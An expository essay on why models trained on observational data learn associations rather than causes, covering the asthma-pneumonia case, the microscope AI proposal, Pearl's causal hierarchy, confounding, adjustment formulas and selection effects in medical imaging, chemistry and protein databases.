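# Association and causation in knowledge read from models trained on observational data

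## Predicting, intervening and reading a trained model

A machine-learning model trained to predict learns whatever regularities help it predict. Much of the data for such training is observational, meaning that it records what happened without the collector setting any variable, as hospital files and shop receipts do. From such data a model can learn an association, a statistical dependence in which knowing one variable changes the best prediction of another. It can learn the association very accurately even when neither variable influences the other. Anyone who looks inside a trained model to find out how the world works therefore has to ask which of its regularities are causal, and whether the model alone is enough to tell.

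A pneumonia study from the 1990s illustrates the difficulty. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes how the study aimed to predict each patient's probability of death, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients. Outpatient care would save money and was safer for low-risk patients, since hospitals are dangerous for people with weak immune systems. One of the methods tested produced readable if-then rules, including a rule that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying than pneumonia patients in general.

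The rule described the records correctly, though it looked like a mistake because doctors consider asthma a serious risk factor. Asthma patients who arrived with pneumonia usually went straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. Caruana (2017), in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, adds that they probably also paid more attention to their breathing and came in sooner. But the predictions were meant for deciding whom to send home, and a hospital that followed the rule would have sent asthma patients away from the care that had lowered their death rate.

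The project's most accurate model was a neural network. On one dataset it scored 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a much simpler method, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking of patients by risk. The researchers still decided not to use it. They could have fixed the asthma problem, for instance by retraining without the asthma patients, but they worried that the network had probably learned similar patterns that nobody could see.

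They had reason to worry. Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues went back to one of the datasets, which covered 14,199 patients, 1,542 of whom had died, and trained a new kind of model that was both accurate and readable. It reproduced the asthma pattern and also predicted lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, two patterns the 1990s researchers had not noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients also received earlier and more aggressive care, and would edit both patterns out of the model if further investigation confirmed this.

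### A correct answer to another question

Asthma led doctors to give more care, and that care improved survival, so asthma lowered these patients' risk through the care it prompted. This differs from confounding, in which a common cause makes two variables move together although neither affects the other. The asthma rule is even roughly correct about how a history of asthma affects a pneumonia patient's chances, given the way hospitals respond to it. But the people planning to send patients home needed to know how asthma would affect those chances if the hospital stopped responding that way.

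Caruana makes the same point with an insurer, which should use the model unchanged, including what it learned about asthma, to estimate how much money to set aside for its customers' care. The estimate holds because hospitals will go on treating those customers as before, but the same model misleads a doctor who is deciding whom to admit.

Training could not have separated causes from mere correlates, because it only adjusts a model's parameters to fit the predicted risks to the recorded outcomes as closely as possible. The later model was trained on the records of 9,847 patients, which listed 46 features, such as age, heart rate, blood tests and X-ray findings, and whether the patient died. At best, such a model predicts the true death rate among patients with given features when they are treated as these hospitals treated them. Testing on held-out patients does not separate causes from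 correlates either. The 4,352 patients that Caruana and colleagues held back had gone through the same system of care, so a model that lowers the risk score for asthma does better on them.

The 46 features also contain no record of treatment, including intensive care. Doctors at a project meeting used their own knowledge to suggest that intensive care explained the whole pattern. The 2015 paper states their explanation as fact, but in Caruana's later account the doctors called it probable.

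### The microscope proposal

Caruana and colleagues could find the asthma pattern because they had chosen a model that people can read. It adds up one score for each input feature and ten scores for pairs of them, and the total gives the risk. The asthma score is a single negative number, which a doctor can look up and change. A neural network is harder to read. Its internals are its weights (the learned numbers that set the strength of each connection), its activations (the numbers it computes for a particular input), in many networks its attention patterns (how much each part of the input draws on the other parts), and the features, or recurring patterns, that researchers find in all of these. Reading internals means working out from them what the network has learned, rather than only using its predictions.

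Some AI safety researchers have proposed that the main use of powerful models should be to read knowledge out of them. Evan Hubinger described the idea in a 2019 post, *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety*, as his interpretation of what Olah, who then led an interpretability team at OpenAI, believed. Olah commented under the post that the account was pretty accurate, and credited the name "microscope AI" to Nick Cammarata. The motive is safety, because an AI system that acts in the world can do damage, whereas people could study a purely predictive model and do the acting themselves. Hubinger gives the example of Google Translate. Most people want its translations, but using it as a microscope would give access to all the linguistic knowledge implicit in it.

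*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) describes the proposal in two steps. First, developers train a predictive model on data they want to understand, while using transparency tools to verify that the model isn't performing any optimisation. Then they use the same tools to find out what the model has learned from the data, and people base their decisions on that.

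Most doubts about this concern practicality. According to Hubinger, Olah himself thought microscopes were unlikely to compete with systems that act. Daniel Filan, reviewing the post a year or so later, proposed Go as a test. Players had learned a good deal from watching the moves and win estimates of Go programs, but he knew of no new Go knowledge that had come from looking inside them. In chess, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point to later work in which concepts drawn from a model improved the play of grandmasters. But chess is an easy case, because players can test any suggestion on the board.

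The pneumonia case raises a different doubt, which would remain even if the tools worked perfectly. Hubinger's premise is that inspecting a model gives useful information about the data it was trained on. The asthma rule fits that premise, since it was easy to read and true of the data. The problem arises when people act on what they have read, because sending a patient home changes the process that produced the data. Reading the rule was still worthwhile because it prompted the doctors to ask why asthma patients did so well, but the doctors supplied the causal part of the answer.

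### Causal graphs and the do-notation

Statisticians and computer scientists have a notation that keeps these questions apart. Its basic object is the structural causal model, a set of equations stating how its causes and chance produce each variable. In the formal definition that Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl’s Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, give, it has four parts: background variables U, whose values come from outside the model; the variables V under study; one function for each variable in V; and a probability distribution over U. A much simplified model of the pneumonia patients needs only asthma (A), care (C) and death (D):

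A = f_A(U_A)

C = f_C(A, U_C)

D = f_D(A, C, U_D)

The right-hand side of each equation determines the left, so asthma influences care but not the reverse. Drawing an arrow from each cause to whatever it directly affects turns the equations into a causal graph, here with the arrows A → C, C → D and A → D. The last arrow represents the harm that asthma itself does, whatever care the patient gets.

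Larger graphs are combinations of three small shapes, which Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, use to work out which variables a graph allows to be associated:

- In a chain, A → C → D, asthma affects care and care affects death. The chain makes A and D associated, but that association disappears among patients who all received the same care.
- In a fork, C ← A → D, asthma affects both care and death. Care and death would then be associated even if care did nothing at all. Holding A fixed removes the association.
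- In a collider, two arrows meet. Suppose very low blood pressure (B) also sends people to intensive care, so that A → C ← B. Asthma and low blood pressure may be unrelated among patients at large. Within intensive care they become associated, because a patient there who has no asthma is more likely to have low blood pressure.

The expression do(C = home) represents an action by replacing the equation for C with C = home and leaving the other equations unchanged. Care then no longer depends on asthma, because someone outside the system has set it. Wang and colleagues warn that the assumption that the other equations stay the same can fail, since a treatment may change how patients behave. For instance, a patient sent home with pneumonia might go to another hospital.

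With this notation the error in the asthma rule becomes a matter of arithmetic. What a predictive model learns is

P(D | A = 1) = Σ_c P(D | A = 1, C = c) × P(C = c | A = 1),

where the sum runs over the kinds of care. The second factor is the hospital's own admission habit. Take some invented figures: 95% of asthma patients go to intensive care and the rest go home, and an asthma patient dies with probability 6% in intensive care and 40% at home. The death rate in the records is then 0.95 × 0.06 + 0.05 × 0.40, or 7.7%, comfortably below the 11% or so for all the patients in the dataset. Under do(C = home) it is 40%. A model that predicts 7.7% is accurate until somebody uses it to change the habit.

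### Pearl's three levels

In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018), Judea Pearl, the computer scientist who developed the do-notation, sorts questions by what it takes to answer them. The three levels are association, intervention and counterfactuals.

For the pneumonia patients, a question of association is how often those with asthma died, written P(D = 1 | A = 1), which can be calculated directly from the records. A question of intervention is what fraction of asthma patients would die if the hospital sent them all home, or P(D = 1 | A = 1, do(C = home)). A trial could answer that in principle, though no ethics board would allow it. A counterfactual question is about a past case. For example, if a woman with asthma went to intensive care and survived, would she have died at home? No trial can answer that, because nobody can repeat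 her illness with her at home.

Interventions and counterfactuals are easy to confuse, and Wang and colleagues distinguish them with a bet. Someone offers you $10,000 for correctly calling a coin toss, and you call heads and lose. Intervening to call heads instead of tails doesn't change your expected winnings, since either call wins half the time. The counterfactual is that, given the coin came up tails, you would have won $10,000 by calling tails.

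Bareinboim and colleagues give an invented example in which a drug's effect looks different at each of the three levels. A quarter of the patients have a natural resistance to a disease. Nearly all resistant patients have high blood pressure, and no other patients do. Doctors mostly give the drug to people with high blood pressure and withhold it from the rest. All resistant patients survive with the drug, and 70% survive without it. Among the other patients, none survive with the drug, and 30% survive without it.

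If everyone took the drug, 25% would survive, compared with 40% if no one took it. In the records, however, 74% of those who took the drug survived, compared with 32% of those who did not, because most of the drug-takers were resistant to begin with. Among untreated patients who died, only about 2% would have lived had they taken it.

Pearl's rule is that answering a question at one level requires information from that level or a higher one. Bareinboim and colleagues later proved a version of this rule that holds for almost all structural causal models. Pearl applies the rule to deep learning without exception, arguing that a system that optimises some property of the observed data, without reference to anything outside them, stays at the level of association however sophisticated the property is. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) still places supervised and unsupervised learning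 at that level in its table.

The rule allows for outside knowledge, because a causal graph that someone has good reason to believe counts as information from a higher level. In the drug example, an analyst who knew the graph could compare patients with the same blood pressure, weight the results by how common each group is, and recover the correct 25% and 40% from the records alone. Knowing the graph would not have been enough in the pneumonia project, because its records had no column for care.

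## Confounding

Confounding occurs when a third variable, the confounder, influences both of the variables under study, so that they are correlated whether or not either affects the other. The pneumonia records had a different structure, in which asthma changed the care that patients received and the care changed their chances of survival. In do-notation, the effect of X on Y is confounded when a common cause makes P(Y | X = x), the distribution of Y among cases where X happened to equal x, differ from P(Y | do(X = x)), the distribution of Y if somebody set X to x in every case.

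The definition of confounding has to mention the common cause, because reverse causation also makes the association between two variables differ from the causal effect. If a ward offers physiotherapy only to patients who are already getting better, physiotherapy and recovery will be associated in the records. But the recovery led to the physiotherapy, and offering it to everyone might achieve nothing.

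A mediator is also a third variable, but it is a step on the path from cause to effect. If a drug speeds recovery by lowering fever, then fever is a mediator. The association that arises through fever is part of the drug's effect, whereas an association produced by a confounder is not.

Chance can also make two unrelated variables correlate in a small sample. More data reduces this error but not the bias from confounding. A model trained on a million confounded records estimates the same wrong quantity as one trained on a thousand, but more precisely.

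### Reichenbach's principle

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach gave the link between correlation and common causes its standard form in a 1956 book. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle* introduces it with two geysers about a mile apart that erupt at irregular intervals but almost always together, so an observer would suspect a shared source.

Reichenbach's principle covers two events A and B that occur together more often than independent events would, so that P(A and B) > P(A) × P(B). If neither causes the other, they have a common cause C. In the version set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Confusions Involving the Common Cause Principle*, C makes each event more likely and satisfies

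P(A and B | C) = P(A | C) × P(B | C),

with the same equation holding when C is absent. In words, once someone knows whether C happened, learning about A tells them nothing more about B. Philosophers say that C "screens off" A from B.

A variable can meet all these conditions without being a common cause. For example, if the drug works only by lowering fever, then fever screens off the drug from recovery, even though fever is a mediator.

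The best-known exceptions to the common cause principle come from physics. *The common cause principle* (1993) describes a particle that decays into two parts. Because momentum is conserved, measuring the momentum of one part reveals that of the other. If the state before the decay did not determine how the momentum would split, the two measurements remain correlated even given complete knowledge of that state, and nothing earlier screens them off. Certain measurements on pairs of electrons, called Bell experiments, also produce correlations that no common cause can screen off, given some very plausible assumptions. Whether these experiments refute the principle is contentious, because one electron might influence the other directly at a distance.

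The philosopher Elliott Sober gave an exception closer to ordinary data. Sea levels in Venice and bread prices in Britain both rose over centuries, so they correlate strongly without any meaningful common cause. Some philosophers reply that the common cause principle does not apply here, because two drifting series are not repeated draws from one distribution. Either way, a model trained on records spanning many years will pick up correlations of this kind.

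### Simpson's paradox

In the drug example, a confounder made a harmful drug look helpful. Confounding can also make a helpful drug look harmful. Suppose half of 1,000 patients are severely ill and half have a mild case. Doctors treat 80% of the severe cases and 20% of the mild ones.

| | Treated | Untreated |
|---|---|---|
| Severe | 200 of 400 recover (50%) | 40 of 100 recover (40%) |
| Mild | 90 of 100 recover (90%) | 320 of 400 recover (80%) |
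| All patients | 290 of 500 recover (58%) | 360 of 500 recover (72%) |

Treatment raises the recovery rate by ten points in each group, severe and mild, but in the bottom row it seems to lower the rate by fourteen. Statisticians call such a reversal Simpson's paradox. It happens here because four in five treated patients were severely ill, compared with one in five untreated patients, so the bottom row mostly compares severe treated cases with mild untreated ones.

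A doctor should rely on the first two rows here, because severity came before treatment and influenced it. But suppose instead that doctors assign the treatment by coin toss, and the rows record whether the patient later developed a complication. The treatment causes the complication in 80% of those who get it, and 20% of the others develop it anyway. Every number in the table stays the same, but now the bottom row is right, and the treatment does harm because it brings on a complication that makes recovery less likely. A doctor cannot tell from the counts alone which case applies. *Causal inference in statistics* (Pearl, 2009) stresses the assumptions that underlie every causal conclusion, and in this example the conclusion depends on an assumption about whether the rows record something that influenced the treatment or something the treatment caused.

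### The back-door adjustment formula

Write S for severity, T for treatment and R for recovery, with the arrows S → T, S → R and T → R. The recovery rate in the records is

P(R | T = t) = Σ_s P(R | T = t, S = s) × P(S = s | T = t).

The second factor is the mix of severe and mild cases among patients who got treatment t. For the treated, the sum is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.58.

Setting T = t by intervention replaces only the equation for T, so the mix of severe and mild cases stays at its value in the whole population, P(S = s). A severe patient whom somebody decides to treat also has the same chance as the severe patients treated in the records. Therefore

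P(R | do(T = t)) = Σ_s P(R | T = t, S = s) × P(S = s).

Treating everyone gives 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.70, and treating no one gives 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.60. Only the weights differ from the first formula.

The name "back door" refers to the way the path T ← S → R enters T, through an arrow pointing into it. In a larger graph, a set of variables Z replaces S. No variable in Z may be an effect of T, and holding Z fixed must block every back-door path from T to R. The rules for chains, forks and colliders determine which paths are blocked. Holding an effect of a collider fixed can open a path, just as holding the collider itself fixed does. The formula also needs some treated and some untreated patients in every group, since otherwise the records contain no rate to use.

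### Why a perfect predictor does not help

A model trained on these records to predict recovery from treatment alone, and scored by squared error, does best by predicting 58% for treated patients and 72% for untreated ones, with an average error of about 0.223. Predicting the causal rates, 70% and 60%, would raise the error to 0.237, so training steers the model away from them. A bigger network or a hundred times as many patients would only bring the predictions closer to 58% and 72%. Reading the model's internals would not help either. In a logistic regression, the weight on treatment would be about −0.62, which is easy to read but has the wrong sign for a doctor deciding whom to treat.

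If severity were added as an input, a good model would learn the four rates in the upper rows. Someone who knew that severity came before treatment could then average them with equal weights and recover 70% and 60%. The model's predictions would also be more accurate, but that does not make the answer right. If the added input were complications after treatment instead, the model would learn the same four rates and gain the same accuracy, but the same averaging would make a harmful treatment look helpful.

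### Bad controls

Adjusting for everything in the records can give a wrong estimate of a treatment's effect. As the complications example shows, adjusting for a consequence of the treatment can remove or distort the effect under study. The harder cases involve variables that precede treatment. Epidemiologists traditionally counted a variable as a confounder if it was associated with both treatment and outcome and did not lie on the path between them. *Modern Epidemiology*, a standard textbook quoted in Carabali's *Confounding II* (2022), now calls that definition inadequate because adjusting for such a variable can introduce bias.

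Suppose half of all patients are wealthy and, independently, half have a weak heart. Doctors treat 80% of wealthy patients and 20% of the others, but the treatment does nothing. Recovery depends only on the heart. Of patients with weak hearts, 40% recover, compared with 80% of those with strong hearts. Anyone who is wealthy or has a weak heart has had a check-up before falling ill. In the raw records, 60% of treated and 60% of untreated patients recover, which is correct because the treatment has no effect.

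Having had a check-up is associated with treatment, because wealth affects both, and with recovery, because heart health affects both. But it is a collider, a common effect of wealth and heart health. Among people who have had a check-up, those who are not wealthy must have weak hearts, so the untreated are more likely than the treated to have them. In this group, 47% of the untreated recover, compared with 58% of the treated. Adjusting for the check-up in the whole population gives recovery rates of 55% without treatment and 63% with it, so a treatment that has no effect appears to raise recovery by eight percentage points.

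*On the definition of a confounder* (VanderWeele and Shpitser, 2013) proposes that a variable measured before treatment is a confounder if it belongs to some set of such variables that removes all confounding when held fixed, and no smaller part of that set would do so. Severity meets this definition, but the check-up does not, because holding nothing fixed already gives the right answer.

Using that definition requires already knowing which sets of variables are sufficient to adjust for. A more practical rule, also from VanderWeele and Shpitser, is to adjust for every pre-treatment variable that causes the treatment, the outcome or both. According to *Confounder Selection* (2022), they proved that this is sufficient whenever adjusting for some subset of the measured variables is. The check-up causes neither the treatment nor the outcome, so the rule excludes it.

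VanderWeele later amended the rule to deal with instrumental variables, such as a clinic's stock of the drug, which affect the outcome only through the treatment. Adjusting for them tends to make estimates less precise and can amplify the bias from an unmeasured confounder. The bias can grow because, among patients at clinics with equal stocks, differences in treatment depend more on factors such as severity.

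### Hidden confounders and sensitivity analysis

The back-door formula can't adjust for severity if nobody recorded it. A rough record helps, but may remove only part of the bias. Suppose the nurses' notes classify severity correctly for 90% of patients, with errors unrelated to treatment or recovery. Adjusting for the notes gives a recovery rate of 64.4% with treatment and 65.6% without. This removes more than half of the error, but the treatment still appears to lower the recovery rate by 1.2 points when it actually raises it by ten. VanderWeele and Shpitser call a variable that reduces bias without eliminating it a "surrogate confounder".

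Researchers can use sensitivity analysis to estimate how strong an unmeasured confounder would have to be to explain an association. Jerome Cornfield and colleagues published a famous early example in 1959. If a hidden trait were the only reason smokers had nine times the lung cancer risk of non-smokers, it would have to be at least nine times as common among smokers, and nobody could name a plausible trait that was.

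Peng Ding and Tyler VanderWeele generalised the argument in 2016. Let a be the largest ratio by which the hidden variable's categories differ in frequency between the two treatment groups, and b the largest ratio by which the variable changes the outcome's probability within a group. Confounding can then inflate the observed ratio of outcome rates by at most

B = a × b / (a + b − 1).

In the patient example, untreated patients recover 72/58 = 1.24 times as often as treated ones. Mild cases are four times as common among the untreated, so a = 4, and they recover up to twice as often as severe cases, so b = 2. This gives B = (4 × 2)/(4 + 2 − 1) = 1.6, which exceeds 1.24, so differences in severity are enough to explain the association and reverse it. A hidden variable with a = b = 1.5 would give B = 1.125, too small to explain the association. If a and b are equal, each must be at least about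 1.8 to explain it.

The calculation estimates how strong a hidden cause would have to be to account for the association, but it cannot show whether such a cause exists. That is a medical question, and answering it requires information from outside the data.

### Scanners and hospitals as cues

This problem recurs in medical imaging. A hospital's equipment leaves marks on its images, and its patients may be sicker or healthier than those elsewhere. The marks then predict disease, even though they neither cause it nor result from it.

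Bender, Knopp and colleagues (2026), in *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models*, tested this with photoacoustic imaging, which sends laser pulses into tissue and records the resulting ultrasound. They had calf images of 295 people, 153 of whom had peripheral artery disease, a narrowing of the arteries that supply the legs. The images came from two scanners of the same model. Even after the researchers corrected for known hardware faults, such as broken sensors, a network trained to tell the scanners apart did so perfectly. It still scored 0.98, on the same scale as the pneumonia models, when given only a 3-millimetre square of tissue at several wavelengths. The score for detecting the disease was much lower, about 0.77.

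They then trained disease classifiers on sets of 96 people, each with 48 people from each scanner and 48 who were ill. They varied only the correlation between scanner and illness, from −1 to 1 in steps of 0.25, with five training samples at each step. A correlation of 0.5 in either direction means that 36 of the 48 ill people came from one scanner. They tested each classifier on 64 other people, balanced for scanner, sex and health, and used the results to calculate how it would perform under any other correlation.

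The classifiers trained without a correlation performed about equally well across the test data. Those trained at a correlation of −0.5 did well only where the test data preserved or strengthened it. Bias was already visible at a correlation of 0.25, and at the extremes the classifiers sorted people purely by scanner. The two scanners were different versions of the same model, so two identical machines might differ less.

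Heat maps of the image regions that most influenced the predictions showed that, without a correlation, the classifiers relied mainly on the centre of the image, where disease should show. With a strong correlation, they relied increasingly on the area above the skin and on an arc of electronic noise. This error was easy to see on the maps because there are no arteries above the skin. Confounding by age would be harder to detect. The ill people were on average 72 years old and the healthy ones 66, and a classifier that used signs of ageing in the tissue would produce a plausible map.

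*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the images from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH). Ranking the images by hospital alone gave an area under the ROC curve (AUC) of 0.861 on the two sets combined. A network trained on both sets had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from the same mixture, but only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on the NIH images alone. Its AUC was 0.815 on images from Indiana, which were not in its training data.

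To isolate the cause, Zech and colleagues built training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each of the two hospitals, and changed only how the pneumonia cases were split between them. When the hospitals had equal pneumonia rates, the network scored about as well on images from Indiana as on images from the two training hospitals. When the rates differed roughly tenfold, its score rose on images from the training hospitals, but the gain did not carry over to Indiana. Using the hospital as a cue helped the network predict pneumonia as long as the images came from the same two hospitals.

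Correcting the images or features afterwards has had limited success. In *Do Center Biases Propagate?*, Carretero, Meseguer and colleagues (2026) tested six models that turn tissue slides into numerical features, raising the correlation between hospital and diagnosis in steps. Accuracy generally fell as the correlation rose, though two models largely kept their accuracy on one breast cancer dataset. ComBat, a standard method for removing hospital-specific differences, improved the overall score in 14 of 48 configurations and lowered it in 34.

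A confounder can show up in a model's internals without causing the model's failures. Bender and colleagues found scanner information in the early layers even of classifiers that were trained without a correlation and showed no notable scanner bias in their predictions. Luu and Tuchinov (2026), in *Dataset-Specific Encoding of Image Content Underlies Cross-Dataset Failure*, examined eight ways of turning brain scans into features, across 17 public datasets. Most failed to carry over to a new dataset when used to recognise the type of MRI scan. None of the four methods used to erase the dataset's signature fixed this, because the features encoded the scan type itself differently in each dataset.

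## Selection effects

A dataset can also mislead because of cases missing from it. A selection effect is a distortion that occurs when the variables under study influence which cases enter the data. It usually works through a collider. If two independent variables both influence whether a case enters the data, they become associated among the cases that do.

The statistician Joseph Berkson described the problem in 1946 for hospital records, where two unrelated diseases can seem linked because either may bring a person to hospital. Drug compounds give a simple example of this effect, known as Berkson's paradox. Suppose a laboratory makes 100 compounds. Half are potent, half are easy to synthesise, and the two properties are independent, so there are 25 compounds of each combination. The chemists report a compound only if it has at least one of the two properties.

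| | Potent | Weak | Share potent among reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to make | 25 reported | 25 reported | 50% |
| Hard to make | 25 reported | 25 not reported | 100% |

Among the 75 reported compounds, every hard-to-make one is potent, compared with half of the easy ones. A model trained on the reports will learn this pattern accurately, and anyone who reads the model will find a trade-off between potency and ease of synthesis that does not exist in the underlying chemistry. A chemist who followed the model and chose hard-to-make compounds for the next round would do much more work and find half of them potent, the same proportion as among easy ones.

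A less strict filter would have a similar effect. If the chemists reported 90% of the compounds with at least one merit and 10% of those with neither, 90% of the hard-to-make compounds in the reports would be potent, while the figure for the easy ones would still be 50%.

### How selection differs from confounding

Nothing in this example causes both potency and ease of synthesis, so there is no confounder, and records of all 100 compounds would show no association. Confounding would remain even in complete records, because a common cause acts on the whole population. Bareinboim and Tian (2015), in *Recovering Causal Effects from Selection Bias*, note that each problem can occur without the other, since confounding can be present in a perfect random sample and selection bias can arise when a treatment is perfectly randomised.

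Selection can bias even a randomised trial, although randomisation is the standard remedy for confounding. Suppose a coin toss decides which patients get a drug, and very ill patients cannot tolerate its side effects. Those given the drug drop out, while equally ill patients on the placebo stay. The remaining treated patients were therefore healthier to begin with, on average, than the remaining placebo patients, so the drug looks better than it is.

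Confounding and selection also need different remedies, because holding a confounder fixed removes the association it produces, but holding a collider fixed creates one. An analyst who adjusts for a collider by mistake can drop the adjustment. With selection, data collection has already fixed the collider, and the analyst lacks the excluded cases needed to undo this.

### What chemists choose to try

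A scientific result passes through several filters before a model can train on it. Somebody has to try the experiment. The organism, patient or sample has to survive long enough for study, and somebody has to measure it. Then a journal has to publish the result and a database has to include it. The chance of passing any of these filters may depend on the variables that researchers later want to relate.

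*Anthropogenic biases in chemical reaction data hinder exploratory inorganic synthesis* (Jia, Lynch and colleagues, 2019) gives unusually direct evidence of selection in what chemists choose to try. The study looked at metal oxide crystals that chemists grow in heated water using organic molecules called amines. The main crystal database held 5,010 such structures made with 415 different amines, but 70 of the amines appeared in 79% of the structures. Someone reading the database might conclude that those 70 are the best at forming crystals.

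To check whether the popular amines work better, Jia and colleagues took 55 amines of similar cost, 27 of them popular and 28 rare in the database or absent from it. They ran about ten reactions with each, 548 in total, choosing the acidity and the amount of amine at random. Of the popular amines, 17 (63%) gave at least one good crystal, compared with 21 (75%) of the others, a difference that chance could easily produce. Cost and availability did not explain the preference either, so the researchers attribute it to chemists' habit of reusing what they know to work.

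An option can also be less common than its merits justify. Jia and colleagues cite protein crystals, for which 36% of database entries report polyethylene glycol as an additive, although its true success rate is 59%.

Their own laboratory had similar habits. Over three years, three students had run 557 reactions to make one family of compounds, almost all at pH 8, the value used in an earlier publication. The random experiments succeeded over a wide range of pH. The team then trained some models to predict success from 467 of the reactions that people had chosen, and others from 370 random reactions with the same 37 amines. On 110 new experiments, the best model trained on human choices was right 69% of the time, compared with 79% for the best model trained on random reactions. Only 41 of the 110 experiments succeeded, so always predicting failure would have been right 63% of the time. The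 model trained on human choices identified 46% of the successes, and the one trained on random reactions identified 85%.

The test favoured the random data somewhat, because the researchers drew the test conditions at random too. But the students' data were poor because they had explored so little. Unreported results cannot explain the gap, since the students' data included their failures.

Reaction conditions show the same influence of habit on a larger scale. In *Machine Learning May Sometimes Simply Capture Literature Popularity Trends*, Beker, Roszak and colleagues (2022) gathered more than 10,000 published examples of Suzuki coupling, a palladium-catalysed reaction that joins two ring-shaped fragments. They trained neural networks to predict which type of base and solvent the chemists had used. Always guessing carbonate, the most popular base, was right 77% of the time, and the best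 basic network was right 81% of the time. For solvents, sorted into six classes, always guessing the most popular class was right 30% of the time, and the best network 52%. The gain for solvents is real, although Beker and colleagues call the networks hardly better than guessing by popularity.

A model can predict which conditions a chemist used without predicting which work best. One comparison used 316 cases in which chemists had run the same coupling under two sets of conditions, with yields more than 10% apart. Picking the more popular conditions identified the better yield 44% of the time. Three previously published models were right 35%, 47% and 51% of the time, so none did noticeably better than chance.

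Beker and colleagues suspect a feedback loop in which chemists choose the conditions reported most often in the literature, making those conditions even more common. Genheden, Mårdh and colleagues (2022), in *Prediction of the Chemical Context for Buchwald‐Hartwig Coupling Reactions*, trained similar models on a company's electronic notebooks and found that the models needed periodic retraining because the conditions chemists use change over time.

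### Missing failures

Chemists publish far more successes than failures. In the Suzuki data the average yield was 77%, and predicting 77% for every reaction gave an average error of 16.3 points, barely worse than the 15.6 of the best basic network. *What can reaction databases teach us about Buchwald–Hartwig cross-couplings?* also reports yields that skew high for another coupling reaction, possibly because chemists kept improving the low-yielding reactions. When nobody has reported a set of conditions, the reaction may have failed or nobody may have tried it, and the literature doesn't show which.

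Databases also filter the data. The crystal database that Jia and colleagues used accepts only structures, so it leaves out experiments that produced no good crystal. The Protein Data Bank, the main public archive of protein structures, likewise favours proteins that crystallise. *A probabilistic view of protein stability, conformational specificity, and design* suggests that this bias may explain why its method failed to design more stable proteins than an existing one did.

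Model builders who lack negative examples sometimes construct them, which can introduce a new selection effect. Databases list pairs of proteins that bind to each other, but nobody can prove that two proteins never do. Researchers therefore tend to pair proteins at random and label these pairs as non-binding. *Protein Language Models are Accidental Taxonomists* (Hallee, Peleg and colleagues, 2025) describes a flaw in this method when the data cover many species. Both proteins come from the same species in nearly all the real pairs, but in only about 31% of the random ones. A program that only detected whether two proteins share a species could therefore reach 85% accuracy.

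Models trained on such data averaged 0.71 on new pairs built in the same way, on a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. They averaged only 0.23 when the non-binding pairs also came from within one species. Models trained on same-species non-binding pairs scored 0.34 on that harder test. The models trained on the flawed data still did better than chance, so they had learned something about binding, but much less than their original score implied.

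### Survival and sampling in protein databases

Organisms with badly broken proteins tend to leave no descendants, so the protein sequences that biologists collect are mostly ones that work. A protein language model, trained to predict parts of these sequences from the rest, can assign a likelihood to any new sequence. Protein designers often use this likelihood as a proxy for fitness, meaning how well the protein does its job.

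But the likelihood also depends on which organisms biologists decided to sequence. Ding and Steinhardt (2024), in *Protein language models are biased by unequal sequence sampling*, found that models give systematically higher likelihoods to proteins from certain species, whatever the protein. They traced this largely to unequal numbers of sequences in the databases. Their count for each species also gave partial weight to sequences from its relatives, with less weight the longer ago the two species diverged. According to a summary by Valence Labs, a drug-discovery research group, species accounted for 26% to 69% of the variation in likelihood within a given type of protein, depending on the model.

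Because of this bias, a designer who alters a protein to raise its likelihood under the model may move it towards heavily sequenced species and away from unusual adaptations, such as those of microbes in hot springs. Ding and Steinhardt found that this can be harmful when designing proteins to tolerate heat. In 2025, *From Likelihood to Fitness* reported that sampling biases and evolutionary ancestry affect the likelihood especially as models grow, and proposed a correction.

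### Volunteers

Medical researchers can usually measure only people who agree to take part. UK Biobank, a store of health and genetic data used in more than 3,200 papers, invited 9.2 million people aged 40 to 69 between 2006 and 2010, and 5.5% took part. *Reweighting UK Biobank corrects for pervasive selection bias due to volunteering* (van Alten, Domingue and colleagues, 2024) compared 491,268 of the participants with 687,491 people in a census sample of the same ages and areas. It found that 4.4% of the participants reported poor health, against 9.3% of the census sample, even though the participants were about three and a half years older on average.

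The associations between variables were also wrong. Volunteers born before 1950 were slightly less likely than younger volunteers to report poor health, but in the census, people born before 1950 were about five percentage points more likely than younger people to report it. Age and health both influence who volunteers, which makes participation a collider. The direction of the bias depends on how the two influences combine, so a researcher cannot assume that it only weakens an association.

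Selection can also mislead without involving a collider or creating a spurious association. If a treatment affects volunteers differently from other people, an estimate may be right for the volunteers and wrong for everyone else.

### When selected data are enough

Let E = 1 for cases that enter the data. The data then give P(Y | X, E = 1), while the aim is P(Y | X), the distribution in the whole population. In *Recovering from Selection Bias in Causal and Statistical Inference*, Bareinboim, Tian and Pearl (2014) call P(Y | X) recoverable if the selected data and the causal graph together determine it. They proved that it is recoverable if and only if Y is independent of E given X.

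For the compounds, let X be ease of synthesis and Y potency. If chemists reported easy compounds more often than hard ones, and potency had no effect on reporting, the potency rates in the reports would be correct for both kinds. If potency affects reporting, the rates cannot be recovered from the reports, even when nothing else affects reporting, because potency is a common effect of ease of synthesis (if ease matters at all) and everything else that determines potency.

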